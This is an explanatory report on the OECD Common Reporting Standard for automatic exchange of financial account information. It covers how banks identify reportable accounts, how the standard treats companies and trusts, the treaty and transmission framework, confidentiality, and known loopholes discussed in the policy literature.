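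The same article points out that people who keep assets in the United States still owe tax at home. This is a weak defence, since the same was true of people who hid money in Switzerland before 2005. More relevantly, the United States answers requests for information and sends some data automatically, so an individual with an ordinary savings account there may well appear in their home country's records. The CRS also narrows the gap by requiring banks in participating countries to identify the people behind accounts held by professionally managed investment entities in non-participating countries. This rule does not cover accounts at American banks.

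The United States can therefore fairly be called a haven for accounts held behind shell companies, but not for foreigners' personal savings accounts. For someone willing to set up such a company, an American bank offers much of the secrecy that Swiss banks used to provide. The rules don't show how many people do this, because foreigners also have many honest reasons to invest in the United States. The later section on the effects of automatic exchange covers studies that trace the money.

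The US government has been more willing to join the OECD's newer standard for crypto-assets. According to IFC Review, the Treasury sent draft regulations for White House review in November 2025, aiming to join by 2029. The IRS would then receive reports from foreign crypto exchanges on American customers, which may make this standard more attractive to Washington than the CRS.

FATCA itself has had fewer changes. Foreign banks still lack the taxpayer numbers of some American customers, and the IRS has extended its relief for such cases through 2027, according to EY (2026). During the 2024 campaign, President Trump promised to end taxes on the worldwide income of Americans abroad, but the large tax act of 2025 left this out, the accounting firm Eide Bailly noted. A bill introduced in December 2024 would have let qualifying citizens abroad choose to pay US tax only on income from American sources.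 It expired with that Congress, and nobody had reintroduced it by mid-2026, according to Greenback Tax Services' *Residence-Based Taxation for Americans Abroad*.

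## Which accounts must a bank report, and how does it find them?

To apply the CRS, a bank has to find out where its customers are tax resident, including customers who opened their accounts decades ago and were never asked. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange* (2014) contains the rules, but each participating state has to enact them before they bind its banks. Singapore's *Income Tax (International Tax Compliance Agreements) (Common Reporting Standard) Regulations 2016* (2016), for example, take many definitions straight from the standard and refer readers to the OECD's commentary for their meaning.

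### Institutions and accounts

The standard covers four kinds of financial institution:

| Institution | Test | Typical accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Depository institution | Accepts deposits in a banking or similar business | Current, savings and term deposit accounts |
| Custodial institution | Earns at least 20% of its gross income from holding financial assets for others and related services | Accounts that hold a customer's shares or bonds |
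| Investment entity | Earns at least 50% of its gross income from trading or managing investments for customers, or from its own investments if another financial institution manages it | Investors' shares in the entity and their loans to it |
| Specified insurance company | Issues annuities or insurance policies with a cash value | Those annuities and policies |

The income tests cover the last three years, or the institution's whole existence if that is shorter. The standard counts investors' stakes in an investment fund as accounts, since a fund keeps no accounts in the everyday sense. If a resident of France buys units directly from a fund in Singapore, the fund must report her just as a bank would.

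An institution reports to the state where it operates. For example, a French bank's branch in Singapore reports to Singapore.

Some institutions present little risk of tax evasion and do not have to report. They include governments, central banks and many pension funds. A broad workplace pension fund qualifies only if no single member has a right to more than 5 per cent of its assets. The standard also excludes certain accounts, mainly:

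- regulated pension accounts with tax advantages, if the rules limit contributions to 50,000 dollars a year or 1 million dollars over a lifetime
- other savings accounts with tax advantages, if they have the same yearly limit and restrict withdrawals to a purpose such as education
- life insurance that ends before the insured person turns 90 and has no value that anyone can withdraw while it runs
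- the account of a dead person's estate, if the bank has a copy of the will or death certificate
- escrow accounts, such as one that holds the deposit on a house until the sale goes through.

A state may also exclude other low-risk institutions and accounts, as long as this does not frustrate the purpose of the standard. Some wealth falls outside the rules because it is not a financial asset. If the French resident owns a flat in Singapore in her own name, nobody reports it under the CRS.

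Of the remaining accounts, the bank reports those held by tax residents of a partner state. It also reports the account of a passive entity, such as a company that mainly holds investments, if a person who controls the entity lives in a partner state. It does not report accounts held by listed companies, governments or other financial institutions.

### New customers

The checks depend on whether the customer opened the account before or after the rules took effect. In Singapore the dividing date was 1 January 2017, according to International Adviser. For an individual's new account, whatever its size, the bank takes these steps:

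1. It obtains a self-certification, in which the customer gives their name, home address, date of birth, every country of tax residence and a taxpayer number for each partner state among them. The bank may fill in the form beforehand from its own records, except for the tax residence.
2. It compares the form with the identity documents and other information that it collected when opening the account, including its anti-money-laundering file.
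3. If they conflict, it obtains a corrected form or a reasonable explanation, with supporting documents where appropriate.
4. If the customer is resident in a partner state, it reports the account every year.
5. If it later has reason to think that the form is wrong, for instance because the customer has moved abroad, it obtains a new one.

Under the OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2023), the bank must reject the form if a "reasonably prudent person" in its position would question the claim, but it does not have to investigate the customer. In one example from the commentary, a woman's stated tax residence does not match the home address in the bank's file. The bank may accept the form once she explains that she is a diplomat and shows her diplomatic passport. Students and cross-border workers can also have innocent explanations for a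 mismatch.

Normally the bank needs the form on the day the account opens. In the few situations where this is impossible, such as when a court order changes the account holder, the bank has up to 90 days to obtain and check the form, or less if its annual report is due sooner.

### Older accounts

Holders of older accounts had never filled in a self-certification, so the standard lets a bank rely largely on its own records instead of getting one from every holder. It requires a more thorough search when an account's balance is above 1 million dollars.

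To apply this threshold, the bank adds up the customer's accounts with it and its related companies, but only those its computer systems link. A customer with three accounts of 400,000 dollars each is above the threshold if the accounts share a client number. If the systems don't link them, each account may count separately, unless a relationship manager (the employee who looks after the customer) knows that they belong together.

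For an individual with up to 1 million dollars, the procedure is as follows:

1. If the bank has a current home address based on documentary evidence, it may treat the customer as tax resident there and stop.
2. Otherwise it searches its electronic records for "indicia", or signs that the customer lives in a partner state. These are a record of residence there, a postal or home address, a telephone number (if the bank has no local number for the customer), a standing instruction to transfer money to an account there, and a power of attorney for someone with an address there. The standing instruction does not count for deposit accounts.
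3. If it finds nothing, it takes no further action until new information appears or the balance passes 1 million dollars.
4. If it finds any of these signs, it treats the customer as resident in every partner state to which they point, unless further documents rebut them.
5. If it finds only an instruction to hold the customer's mail, or an address in care of someone else, it searches its paper files or asks the customer for a self-certification or other evidence.

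Above 1 million dollars, the bank may not stop at the address:

1. It carries out the same electronic search.
2. It searches the customer's main paper file and, where necessary, documents from the last five years, such as the account-opening contract and any power of attorney. It can skip this step if its database already has fields for all the relevant information.
3. It asks the relationship manager, if there is one, whether they know that the customer is resident in a partner state. If they do, the bank must report the account even if the files contain no sign of it.
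4. It follows up any signs as it would for a smaller account. If there is only a hold-mail instruction or a care-of address, it must obtain evidence from the customer.

The searches are largely a one-off exercise, but the question to the relationship manager comes up again in later years.

Suppose a customer with an older account has a home address in Singapore but only a French telephone number. To avoid reporting the account to France, the bank needs both a self-certification that does not list France and documentary evidence that the customer is not resident there. The same applies to a French address or a standing instruction. For a power of attorney, either document is enough. The bank may instead report the account without seeking these documents, so France can receive a report about someone who owes it no tax. If the customer also had a postal address in Germany, Germany could receive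 a report too.

If a bank has only a hold-mail instruction or a care-of address and cannot obtain better evidence of the customer's residence, it reports an "undocumented account" to its own tax authority. The authority must then find out from the bank why the information is missing. For an account above 1 million dollars, the bank must repeat its search every year until it establishes the customer's residence.

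The procedure for companies and other entities is simpler at this stage. The bank can ignore an older entity account until its balance exceeds 250,000 dollars at the end of a year. It then checks whether the entity's place of incorporation or address is in a partner state. If so, it reports the account, unless a self-certification or other reliable information shows that the entity is not reportable. It must also find out whether the entity is passive and who controls it. New entity accounts have no such threshold, and the bank needs a self-certification from the start.

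### A French customer in Singapore

In early January 2025, Ms Moreau, who lives in Nantes, opens a savings account at a bank in Singapore and deposits 1 million euros. On the form she names France as her only country of tax residence and gives her French taxpayer number. Her passport and a recent electricity bill match the form, so the bank accepts it and marks the account as reportable to France. If she had named Singapore instead, the bank would have had to ask questions because of the address on the bill.

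By 31 December the account has earned 40,000 euros of interest. *CRS Filing Requirements*, a page from the Singapore tax authority (IRAS), sets a deadline of 31 May 2026 for the bank's report. (A Singapore institution with no reportable accounts must file a return saying so.) Singapore must send the information to France within nine months of the end of the year, by the end of September 2026.

The amended CRS, which the OECD published in 2023, will add more information to the record. Singapore expects to begin exchanging information under it in 2028, according to IRAS's *Common Reporting Standard (CRS)*, so the additions should first appear in the bank's report for 2027.

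| Item | Entry for Ms Moreau | In reports from |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Name, address in Nantes, tax residence in France | 2025 |
| Identification | French taxpayer number and date of birth | 2025 |
| Account | Account number | 2025 |
| Institution | Bank's name and identifying number | 2025 |
| Balance on 31 December 2025 | 1,040,000 euros | 2025 |
| Interest in 2025 | 40,000 euros | 2025 |
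| Self-certification | Valid | 2027 |
| Type of account | Deposit account | 2027 |
| Older or new account | New | 2027 |
| Joint account | No | 2027 |

The record sent to the French authority does not include the source of the million euros or the deposits and withdrawals during the year. If Ms Moreau closed the account in November, the bank would report the closure and the interest but would not have to give the balance.

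If she had bought shares and bonds through the bank, it would have reported her dividends, interest and other income, and the total proceeds of any sales, but not what she had paid for the investments. If she had sold shares for 500,000 euros that had cost her 480,000, the French tax authorities would have learned of the 500,000 but needed other evidence to calculate her 20,000 gain.

If the bank does not have the taxpayer number or date of birth of a customer with an older account, it must make reasonable efforts to obtain them by the end of the second year after it identified the account as reportable. In the meantime, it may report the account without them. The 2023 commentary requires at least one attempt a year, such as a letter or a telephone call, but the bank need not block the account if the customer does not reply.

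### What the amended CRS adds

The revision extends the rules to electronic money, such as a balance in euros or dollars that a customer keeps in a payment app and can redeem at face value. Such a balance can be much like a bank deposit to its owner. In the United Kingdom, firms that hold electronic money for customers have counted as depository institutions since 1 January 2026, according to HMRC. The revision also covers digital currencies issued by central banks, and funds and derivatives through which people invest indirectly in crypto-assets.

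To avoid reporting small payment balances, the standard excludes a customer's electronic money if its 90-day average balance never exceeds 10,000 dollars during the year. In the OECD's example, a customer opens an account on 12 October, keeps 10 dollars in it through 31 December, and holds 100,000 dollars in it from 1 January. On 9 January the average reaches (81 × 10 + 9 × 100,000) / 90, or about 10,009 dollars, and the account becomes reportable for the new year. If the customer had emptied the account that day, the average would have stayed below 9,000 dollars, so a large sum can pass through such an account for about a week without being reported.

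The new data fields make the reports easier to interpret. Under the original rules, a bank attributes the whole balance of a joint account to each holder. If Ms Moreau shared her account with a brother in Belgium, both countries would receive a report of 1,040,000 euros, and neither could tell that there was a second owner. The amended report includes the number of joint holders and whether the bank has a valid self-certification, which helps the receiving authority judge how far to trust the stated residence. For entities, it adds the role of each controlling person, so that an authority can distinguish an owner from a manager.

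The original standard required a self-certification for every new account but did not specify what a bank should do if it failed to get one. Under the revised standard, a bank without one must temporarily search its records as it would for an older account and report what it finds.

A person can be a tax resident of two countries under those countries' own laws. Tax treaties contain tie-breaker rules that assign such a person to one country, and the original commentary allowed customers to name only that country on the form. Under the amended CRS, a customer who fills in a new form must name both countries, and the bank reports the account to each one that is a partner state.

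The OECD's Global Forum found in 2025 that 84 of 124 jurisdictions planned to make their first exchanges under the amended CRS in 2027, covering accounts in 2026. The other 40, including some long-standing participants, wanted one to three more years. Some of them chose 2028 so that they could pass the new rules together with those for crypto-assets. During the transition, the same customer may therefore appear in more detail in one country's reports than in another's.

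### Penalties and costs

The standard requires each state to check that its institutions comply, make them keep records of their checks, prohibit schemes to get round the rules and have "effective enforcement provisions", but it sets no fines. A bank may hire another firm to do the work, but it remains responsible for the result. If France finds that a report from Singapore is wrong or incomplete, it notifies Singapore, which must then address the error under its own law. The risk to a bank therefore depends mostly on the state where it operates.

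Under the 2023 commentary, states should take "strong measures" to ensure that banks obtain valid self-certifications. A state could forbid banks to open an account without one, or require them to freeze or close the account if they still lack one after 90 days. It could also fine the bank or the customer. Draft regulations in the United Kingdom required account holders and controlling persons themselves to provide valid self-certifications, according to EMA (2025), a trade body for electronic money firms.

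The OECD's 2025 review found the necessary laws fully or substantially complete in 114 of 118 jurisdictions. Only 63 per cent of the 108 jurisdictions assessed on how the rules work in practice were rated "On Track". That rating also covers how well the exchanges themselves work, but the OECD specifically called for more effective supervision of financial institutions, so in some places a bank that checks its accounts carelessly may go unpenalised.

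The review acknowledges that the financial sector had to invest to comply, but it does not estimate how much. The standard reduces the cost by letting banks reuse their anti-money-laundering files, search most older accounts by computer and skip smaller entity accounts. A common standard also saves them from building a different system for each country that wants information.

For some institutions, the reporting burden was out of proportion to the risk. A charitable foundation with professionally managed investments could count as an investment entity, which made its grant recipients reportable. It then had to check the tax residence of poor students and report their scholarships if they lived abroad. After complaints from the charity sector, the amended CRS allows states to exempt genuine charities once the tax administration has verified their status. The exemption is optional because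 governments feared that investment vehicles would pose as charities.

### How much depends on the customer's word

In Ms Moreau's case, the balance and the interest come from the bank's own records, much as a Danish employer's report of a wage comes from its payroll. But the bank knows that she is tax resident in France mainly because she told it. An error about residence does more damage than an error about interest, because the report may go to the wrong country or to none.

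The bank can catch a lie only if it has conflicting information. It must reject a form without a taxpayer number if information published by the OECD shows that the country named on the form gives one to every tax resident. But it does not have to check the number's format, so an invented number may pass. A customer with genuine papers from a second country can be even harder to catch. For older accounts, the bank relies more on its own files, but these may contain little more than an address the customer supplied years ago.

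The amended CRS allows a stronger check. A state may set up an online service through which its tax authority confirms to a foreign bank that a customer is one of its taxpayers, and the bank can use the resulting code in place of a taxpayer number. This would expose an invented number, but it cannot reveal a tax residence that the customer left off the form, because the bank sends a customer only to the service of a country that the customer has named.

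## How does the standard reach the people behind companies and trusts?

Ms Moreau, the saver from Nantes, could set up a company in the British Virgin Islands and move her million euros from her own account in Singapore to one in the company's name. Under the Savings Directive, the company would have kept her name out of the reports. Under the CRS, the bank has to find out what kind of entity the company is, and for some kinds it must also report the people behind the company.

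### Financial, active or passive

Under the OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2017), the bank checks whether the entity is tax resident in a partner state, and separately whether the people behind it are. The BVI International Tax Authority has pointed out that the same account can therefore be reportable twice. If a German investment company belongs to a French resident, Germany receives a report on the company, and France receives one that names both the company and its owner.

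To decide whether to look for the people behind an entity, the bank works through a short decision tree:

1. If the entity is a financial institution, the bank normally stops, because the entity has reporting duties of its own. The exception is a professionally managed investment entity in a jurisdiction outside the CRS, which the bank treats as passive.
2. If the entity is not a financial institution but is active, the bank also stops.
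3. Any other entity is passive. The bank identifies its controlling persons and reports the account to each partner state in which one of them is tax resident.

An entity is active if, in the previous year, both less than 50 per cent of its gross income was passive and less than 50 per cent of its assets produced passive income or were held to produce it. Passive income includes interest, dividends, gains on financial assets and most rents. In HMRC's *IEIM403430*, a page of worked examples, a plumbing company that earns a little bank interest is active because nearly all its income comes from plumbing. Under the OECD's 2023 commentary, cash counts as a passive asset even in an account that pays no interest, because it could earn interest.

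Other entities are active regardless of these percentages. They include listed companies and their affiliates, government bodies, many charities, the holding companies of trading groups, and businesses that are winding up. A start-up still investing in its future business also qualifies, but only for its first 24 months.

The bank usually relies on the entity's self-certification to establish its type. If the bank cannot establish that the holder of an older account is active or a financial institution, it must presume that the entity is passive. The law of the country where the entity is resident determines whether it is a financial institution, but the law of the country where it banks normally determines whether it is active. A company with accounts in two countries could therefore be active in one and passive in the other, although under the 2023 commentary, states should keep their definitions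 of passive income close to a common list.

### Who counts as a controlling person

The standard ties its definition of controlling persons to the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The FATF expects banks to identify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. A bank can therefore take the names of controlling persons from its anti-money-laundering files. A bank that is not legally required to follow the FATF's 2012 recommendations must still apply similar procedures to new accounts.

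For a company, the bank looks for controlling persons in this order:

1. people with a controlling share of the ownership, usually more than 25 per cent
2. if it finds none, people who control the company by other means, such as an agreement between shareholders
3. if it still finds nobody, the senior manager.

The bank also needs to find out where these people are tax resident, normally from a self-certification by the person or the company. For older accounts of up to 1 million dollars, it may use its existing files. If a listed company controls the account holder, the bank need not look for people behind that company, provided that disclosure rules already make its ownership transparent.

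A trust has no shareholders. Instead, a settlor gives assets to a trustee, who holds them for the beneficiaries, and sometimes a protector supervises the trustee. If the trust is passive, all of these people are controlling persons, as is any other natural person with ultimate effective control. There is no percentage threshold, and it does not matter whether a person exercises control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that this leads to reports on people who may owe no tax on the account. JD Supra's *The OECD Issues an Updated CRS Implementation Handbook* similarly calls data on trustees extraneous.

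These privacy objections are fair, but a test of actual control would be easy to defeat. A settlor can give up every formal power over a trust and still expect a friendly trustee to follow informal wishes. Tax Justice Network's *Observations on CRS Commentaries* (2014) welcomed the improved wording on trusts and foundations but found some provisions unclear.

### A company in the British Virgin Islands

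Suppose Ms Moreau owns all the shares in her company, which keeps the million euros in a savings account at the Singapore bank and does nothing else. All its income and assets are passive, so the bank must identify its controlling persons, in this case Ms Moreau. From the bank's report, the French authority gets the same details about her, the balance and the interest as it would if the account were in her own name, and it also learns that she has a company in the British Virgin Islands.

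The result changes if the company buys bonds with the money and lets an asset management firm trade them at its discretion. The company now earns its income from financial assets, and a financial institution manages it. That makes it an investment entity, and so a financial institution itself, even if it has no staff, office or customers. Since the British Virgin Islands take part in the CRS, the Singapore bank reports neither the company nor the people behind it.

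Ms Moreau's company must then check the tax residence of its only shareholder, Ms Moreau herself, and report her to the authority in the British Virgin Islands, which passes the report to France. Even from an honest report, France would learn less about the income. The Singapore bank would have reported the interest on the bonds, but the company reports the value of her shares and the payments it made to her, which are zero if it keeps all the interest.

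### A family trust

Mr Keller, who lives in Munich, puts 5 million euros of shares and bonds into a trust for his daughter in France and his son in Spain. The trustee, a professional trust company in Jersey, holds the portfolio at the Singapore bank, manages it, and decides each year whether to pay the children anything. This year it pays the daughter's university fees and gives the son nothing.

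The trust company is a financial institution, and the trust is one too because the company manages its portfolio. The Singapore bank therefore reports nobody. To avoid duplication, the trust does not have to report if its trustee reports in full. In the United Kingdom such a trust is called a "Trustee Documented Trust", according to the Charity Tax Group's *CRS*, a flowchart for British trusts.

If Mr Keller had instead made his brother the trustee, and the brother chose the investments himself, no financial institution would manage the trust. The trust would be a passive entity, and the bank would have to identify the people behind it.

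| Person | Does the trust company report them to Jersey? | With the brother as trustee, would the bank report them to Singapore? |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Keller, settlor, in Germany | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee | No, as it is a financial institution | Yes, if the brother lives in a partner state |
| Daughter in France | Yes, because the trust paid her fees | Yes |
| Son in Spain | Not this year | Normally yes |

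Jersey or Singapore then forwards each report to the person's home state. The trust company's report leaves out the son because a trust that is a financial institution reports a discretionary beneficiary only for years in which the beneficiary receives something. A discretionary beneficiary is one whom the trustee may pay but does not have to. The 2023 commentary counts indirect benefits such as school fees, cheap loans and the cancellation of a debt, so the trustee must still report the daughter if it pays her university directly.

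Tax Justice Network (2017) listed the treatment of discretionary beneficiaries before they receive distributions among the weak points that reviews of the CRS should examine. The rule is defensible as long as the son has no income from the trust to declare. But after Mr Keller's death, if the trust pays nothing out, there might be no living person to report, and the Spanish tax authority would not know that a Spanish resident stood to benefit from millions of euros.

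### Why the entity's location matters

If Ms Moreau had set up her professionally managed company in Delaware, it would have no duty to report her to France, because the United States is not part of the CRS. The Singapore bank would therefore have to treat the company as passive and report her itself. The OECD's implementation handbook, *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2018), explains that this rule ensures transparency about the people behind such entities. FATCA's Model 1 agreements have no equivalent.

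The bank looks through an investment entity to the people behind it only if another financial institution manages the entity. It does not look through an American firm that manages money for customers, because such a firm does not exist just to hold one family's wealth.

For an investment entity in a participating jurisdiction, the OECD relies on the entity's own report. This avoids sending the same information twice and spares banks an impossible task with large investment funds. A fund may have thousands of investors, and the bank that holds its portfolio has no reason to know who they are. But the rules treat Ms Moreau's one-woman company in the British Virgin Islands the same way as these funds. If the company fails to report and the local authority does not notice, her secrecy is better protected there than in Delaware.

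### Staying below the thresholds

Ms Moreau could also try to keep her company passive but avoid counting as its owner. If she and three siblings each hold exactly 25 per cent, none of them exceeds the 25 per cent threshold. Unless the bank finds that one of them controls the company in some other way, it treats the senior manager as the controlling person. That manager may be a hired director in the British Virgin Islands, in which case France receives no report.

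Tax Justice Network (2014) criticised the ownership thresholds as too high and objected to the exemption for older entity accounts of up to 250,000 dollars. A lower threshold would catch the four siblings, but a larger family could divide the shares further, and banks would have to identify many more small shareholders in ordinary companies. The CRS would also lose some of the savings from sharing a definition with anti-money-laundering law. Splitting ownership also has a drawback for the evader, who must either let the siblings own their shares or trust them to hand the money back.

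Under the amended CRS, reports will include people's roles, making it easier to see when a bank has reported a manager instead of an owner. Someone who owns 51 per cent of a company and also manages it appears as an owner. For a trust, the report lists every role that the bank must identify. If Ms Moreau's hired director lived in France, the French authority could at least see that the bank had reported a manager and ask who the owners were.

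Banks do not report the owners of active companies. The Tax Justice Network regards this as a major loophole, and owners can sometimes use it without lying. Suppose Ms Moreau's company has its million euros in Singapore, earning 40,000 euros, and also owns a guesthouse worth 1.1 million euros that its own employees run and that takes in 60,000 euros. Passive income is 40 per cent of the total and passive assets are about 48 per cent, so the company is active. The bank does not report Ms Moreau, even though the account has not changed.

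The OECD presumably draws this distinction because almost every working business has a bank account, and reporting all their owners would produce a great deal of data about ordinary commerce. But the 50 per cent tests take no account of size, so a large enough business can hold a large portfolio without its owners being reported. A company can also falsely claim to be active. The bank must reject the claim if it has reason to know the claim is false, but it may know little about a business in another country. The 2023 commentary helps somewhat by adding income from crypto-assets to the list of passive income.

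### Entities that report on themselves

An evader can use a managed company without misleading the bank about the company's type. The bank correctly records the company as a financial institution and does not look for the people behind it, and the owner then makes sure that the company never reports. *Closing the “Shell Bank” Loophole* (Noked and Marcone, 2023) analyses this weakness under FATCA. According to a US Senate Finance Committee report, the largest individual tax evasion case in American history involved this weakness.

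The committee blamed weak enforcement. Noked and Marcone instead blame the Treasury's regulations and its interpretation of the agreements with other governments. Their solution would need neither a new law nor more resources, and they want a similar change to the CRS. One very large case shows that the structure can hide a fortune, but not how common the practice is.

The low evasion rates in the Danish audit experiment were for income reported by third parties. A company controlled by the person it reports on is not a third party in the way a bank is. Parrinello proposes moving the reporting duty from lightly regulated investment entities to banks, which generally have stronger incentives to comply. For companies and trusts with few owners, banks could use the look-through procedure they already apply to managed entities outside the CRS. Widely held funds would need an exemption, and honest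 trustees might see the same family reported twice.

The OECD's amendments have instead clarified which entities are financial institutions. Under the 2023 commentary, a manager must have discretion over at least some of the assets, so a firm that merely provides a trust's registered office does not manage it. If several people share the management, only one of them needs to be a financial institution for the trust to count as managed by one. A trust company also can't avoid the income test by having clients pay its fees to an affiliated law firm. These changes make it harder for a professional trustee to deny that it has reporting duties, but the Singapore bank still has no duty to report Ms Moreau.

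The remaining safeguard is supervision by the state where the entity is resident. The OECD says the Global Forum's second round of reviews, which began in 2023, includes on-site visits and meetings with public and private bodies. Before inspecting a company with one shareholder and no staff, however, an inspector must know that it exists and that it counts as a financial institution.

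## How does the information pass between states, and who may receive it?

Ms Moreau's bank in Singapore reports her account to the local tax authority. Tax authorities normally have to keep information about people secret, and a domestic reporting law does not by itself let them share it with a foreign government. To send her record to France, Singapore needs a treaty that permits the transfer and an agreement with France on what to send and when. France also has to show that it will keep the record safe.

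### The layers of law

The treaty behind most exchanges is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (1988), known as the Multilateral Convention. It also covers other kinds of help, such as collecting another country's tax debts. At first only members of the Council of Europe and the OECD could join. An amended version, in force since June 2011, lets any state ask to join, but the existing parties must decide by consensus to invite it. According to RegFollower, the Convention had 152 participating jurisdictions in March 2026 and was in force in 144 of them.

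Article 6 of the Convention requires the parties to exchange information automatically, but only in the categories of cases and under the procedures that two or more of them have agreed on. A state can therefore belong to the Convention without sending or receiving any automatic reports.

Competent authorities sign the OECD's *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information*, or CRS Multilateral Agreement, which specifies the data to exchange, the deadline and the computer format. In October 2014, 51 countries signed it (FM magazine, *51 countries sign up to automatically exchange financial information*, 2014). Without a common text, the 116 jurisdictions that had begun exchanging by December 2025 would have had to negotiate 6,670 separate agreements to cover every pair.

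| Layer | What it does | Effect on Ms Moreau's record |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting law | Makes institutions identify and report accounts | Her bank must report her to Singapore's tax authority |
| Multilateral Convention | Permits the exchange and restricts the use of the data | Singapore may send the record to France, which must keep it secret |
| CRS Multilateral Agreement | Sets the content, timing and format | Singapore must send it by the end of September 2026 |

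Between EU members, the EU's 2011 directive on administrative cooperation takes the place of both the Convention and the agreement. The 2014 directive that replaced the Savings Directive amended the 2011 one. If Ms Moreau's account were in Frankfurt, Germany would send her record to France under EU law. EU members may use the Convention among themselves only where it permits wider cooperation than EU rules do. The 2011 directive also gives governments less choice, since every member must exchange with all the others, and the European Commission can take a member to the EU's Court of Justice for refusing.

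A tax authority may send the same kind of report under different laws, depending on the destination. According to RegFollower, the Czech Republic published a list of 159 jurisdictions in September 2025 showing which instrument applies to each, such as the Convention, the EU directive or a bilateral tax treaty.

### How two states become partners

Although many authorities sign the same agreement, they exchange information in pairs. In notifications filed with the OECD secretariat, each authority confirms that its reporting law is in place, names its encryption methods and any special data-protection requirements, attaches a completed confidentiality questionnaire, and lists the jurisdictions with which it wants to exchange. Under the OECD agreement, an exchange relationship begins once both authorities have filed their notifications and listed each other, provided the Convention is in effect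 for both.

If State A lists State B in March and State B lists State A in June, their exchange relationship begins in June. If State B leaves State A off its list, the two exchange no information, even though both have signed the agreement.

The Convention can delay the start further because it normally covers only tax periods that begin after the year it enters into force. If a state ratifies it on 10 March 2026, the state becomes a party on 1 July 2026, and the Convention applies to periods from 1 January 2027. Its partners would send their first reports, on accounts in 2027, by September 2028. Two states can agree to start with earlier periods. Armenia moved fairly quickly, signing the CRS Multilateral Agreement in January 2024 (OECD, *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement*, 2025) and sending data to 21 partners in 2025.

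If jurisdictions could choose their partners freely, a tax haven could sign the agreement, list only a few states whose residents had no money there, and claim to take part. To prevent this, the Global Forum's members commit to exchange with every "Interested Appropriate Partner", meaning any jurisdiction that wants the data and meets the standards for keeping it confidential. This duty comes from a political commitment that the Global Forum monitors in public, and is not part of the treaty.

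The commitment seems to have worked, if slowly. OECD figures show how many partners each jurisdiction has served, counting those for which it had no accounts to report:

| Sender | Partners in 2018 | Partners in 2021 | Partners in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 50 | 70 | 86 |
| Switzerland | 36 | 72 | 83 |
| Hong Kong | 40 | 67 | 84 |
| Panama | 32 | 67 | 87 |
| Türkiye | 1 | 68 | 86 |

The original agreement does not provide for exchanging the additional details in the amended CRS. An OECD commentary explains that authorities have to sign an addendum committing them to exchange these details. More than 60 jurisdictions had signed by late 2025. Unless both states have signed, they have no agreed basis for exchanging the new information on joint holders or self-certifications.

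### From Singapore to France

By the end of May 2026, Ms Moreau's bank has reported her account for 2025. Singapore's authority collects the records of all French residents from all its institutions and sends them through the Common Transmission System, a network that the OECD set up for the purpose. The OECD's *Common Transmission System Request for Information* (2023) describes the process:

1. Singapore puts the records into a file in the common format and signs it with its private key, a secret code that proves where the file came from.
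2. It compresses the file and encrypts it so that only France can open it.
3. It adds a readable label, which the system needs to route the package, and uploads everything.
4. France downloads the package, decrypts and decompresses the file, and checks Singapore's signature.

The network can read the address on the encrypted package but not its contents, and it holds the package only until France has collected it. Each authority can also limit which kinds of data its staff may send to or receive from each partner, and during which period, so that Singapore cannot accidentally send account data to a state with which it has no agreement.

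The system went live in September 2017. By 2023, 110 tax administrations were using it for about 150,000 transmissions a year, some of them carrying other kinds of tax information. The supplier's contract was to end by November 2026. The OECD planned to have a new version ready well before then, and asked potential suppliers about encryption that would withstand quantum computers. EU members exchange information among themselves through a separate EU network.

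The information is fairly old when it arrives. If the bank credited interest in January 2025, France might first learn of it 20 months later.

### Who may see the record in France

France must keep Ms Moreau's record as secret as the information it collects at home. Article 22 of the Convention allows only people and bodies concerned with taxes to see the record, including those who assess and collect taxes, prosecute offences, decide appeals or oversee this work. They may use it only for those purposes, but may disclose it in public court proceedings about tax.

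A French detective investigating drug trafficking could use the data from Singapore only if Singapore's competent authority authorised it and Singapore's law permitted such a use. France also needs Singapore's authorisation before it passes the data to a third country. A state that leaves the Convention remains bound by the secrecy rules for as long as it keeps the data.

### Checking that the data will be safe

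The Global Forum assesses whether each jurisdiction can follow these rules before it receives any data, and again afterwards. It examines whether the law protects the information, whether the authority's offices, staff and computer systems keep it secure, and whether the state punishes misuse. A jurisdiction must correct any serious weaknesses before it may receive data or continue to receive it.

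Encryption in transit does not protect the data once the receiving authority opens the file. In July 2019 it emerged that a hacker had copied personal data on several million people from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. A tax authority may hold account reports from dozens of countries, so one poorly protected system can expose people whose own governments and banks have done nothing wrong. Bulgaria continued to send data, to 65 partners in 2019 and 71 in 2020, according to the OECD. This is consistent with the purpose of the assessment, because a state's weak security is a reason to stop sending it reports but does not make the reports it sends less useful.

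An authority must immediately notify the OECD secretariat of any breach of confidentiality, and the secretariat informs all of that authority's partners. Each partner decides for itself whether to suspend the exchange, and may do so at once if it finds "significant non-compliance", which includes breaches of the confidentiality rules and failure to supply timely or adequate information. Ending the relationship requires 12 months' notice.

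Curaçao, a Caribbean island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, sent data to 78 partners in 2024. In 2025 it temporarily suspended its exchanges while reviewing its confidentiality and data-safeguard arrangements. Its financial institutions still had to report their accounts for 2025 by 31 March 2026, according to Belastingdienst Curaçao's *Notice to Financial Institutions* (2026). The island may therefore be able to forward the reports later.

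Singapore responded by removing Curaçao from its list of reportable jurisdictions for 2025 while keeping it on the list of participating ones, RegFollower reported. Singapore's banks therefore had no duty to report Curaçao's residents for that year. They could still treat a professionally managed investment company in Curaçao as a financial institution and ignore the people behind it. If Ms Moreau had set up her company there instead of in the British Virgin Islands, neither Singapore nor Curaçao would have told France about her while the suspension lasted. Removing Curaçao from both lists would have closed this gap but made banks reclassify every such company for what might be a short interruption.

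Outsiders cannot easily judge how often security problems interrupt exchanges. In *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission*, a letter to the OECD, Noseda (2025), a lawyer at Mishcon de Reya, asked how many jurisdictions had suffered breaches of CRS data and how many had seen transfers blocked. Noseda wrote that at least one participating jurisdiction had confirmed that transfers to a partner had been interrupted because of "a possible security incident". The letter did not name the partner. The timing would fit Curaçao, but that is not enough to identify it as the partner.

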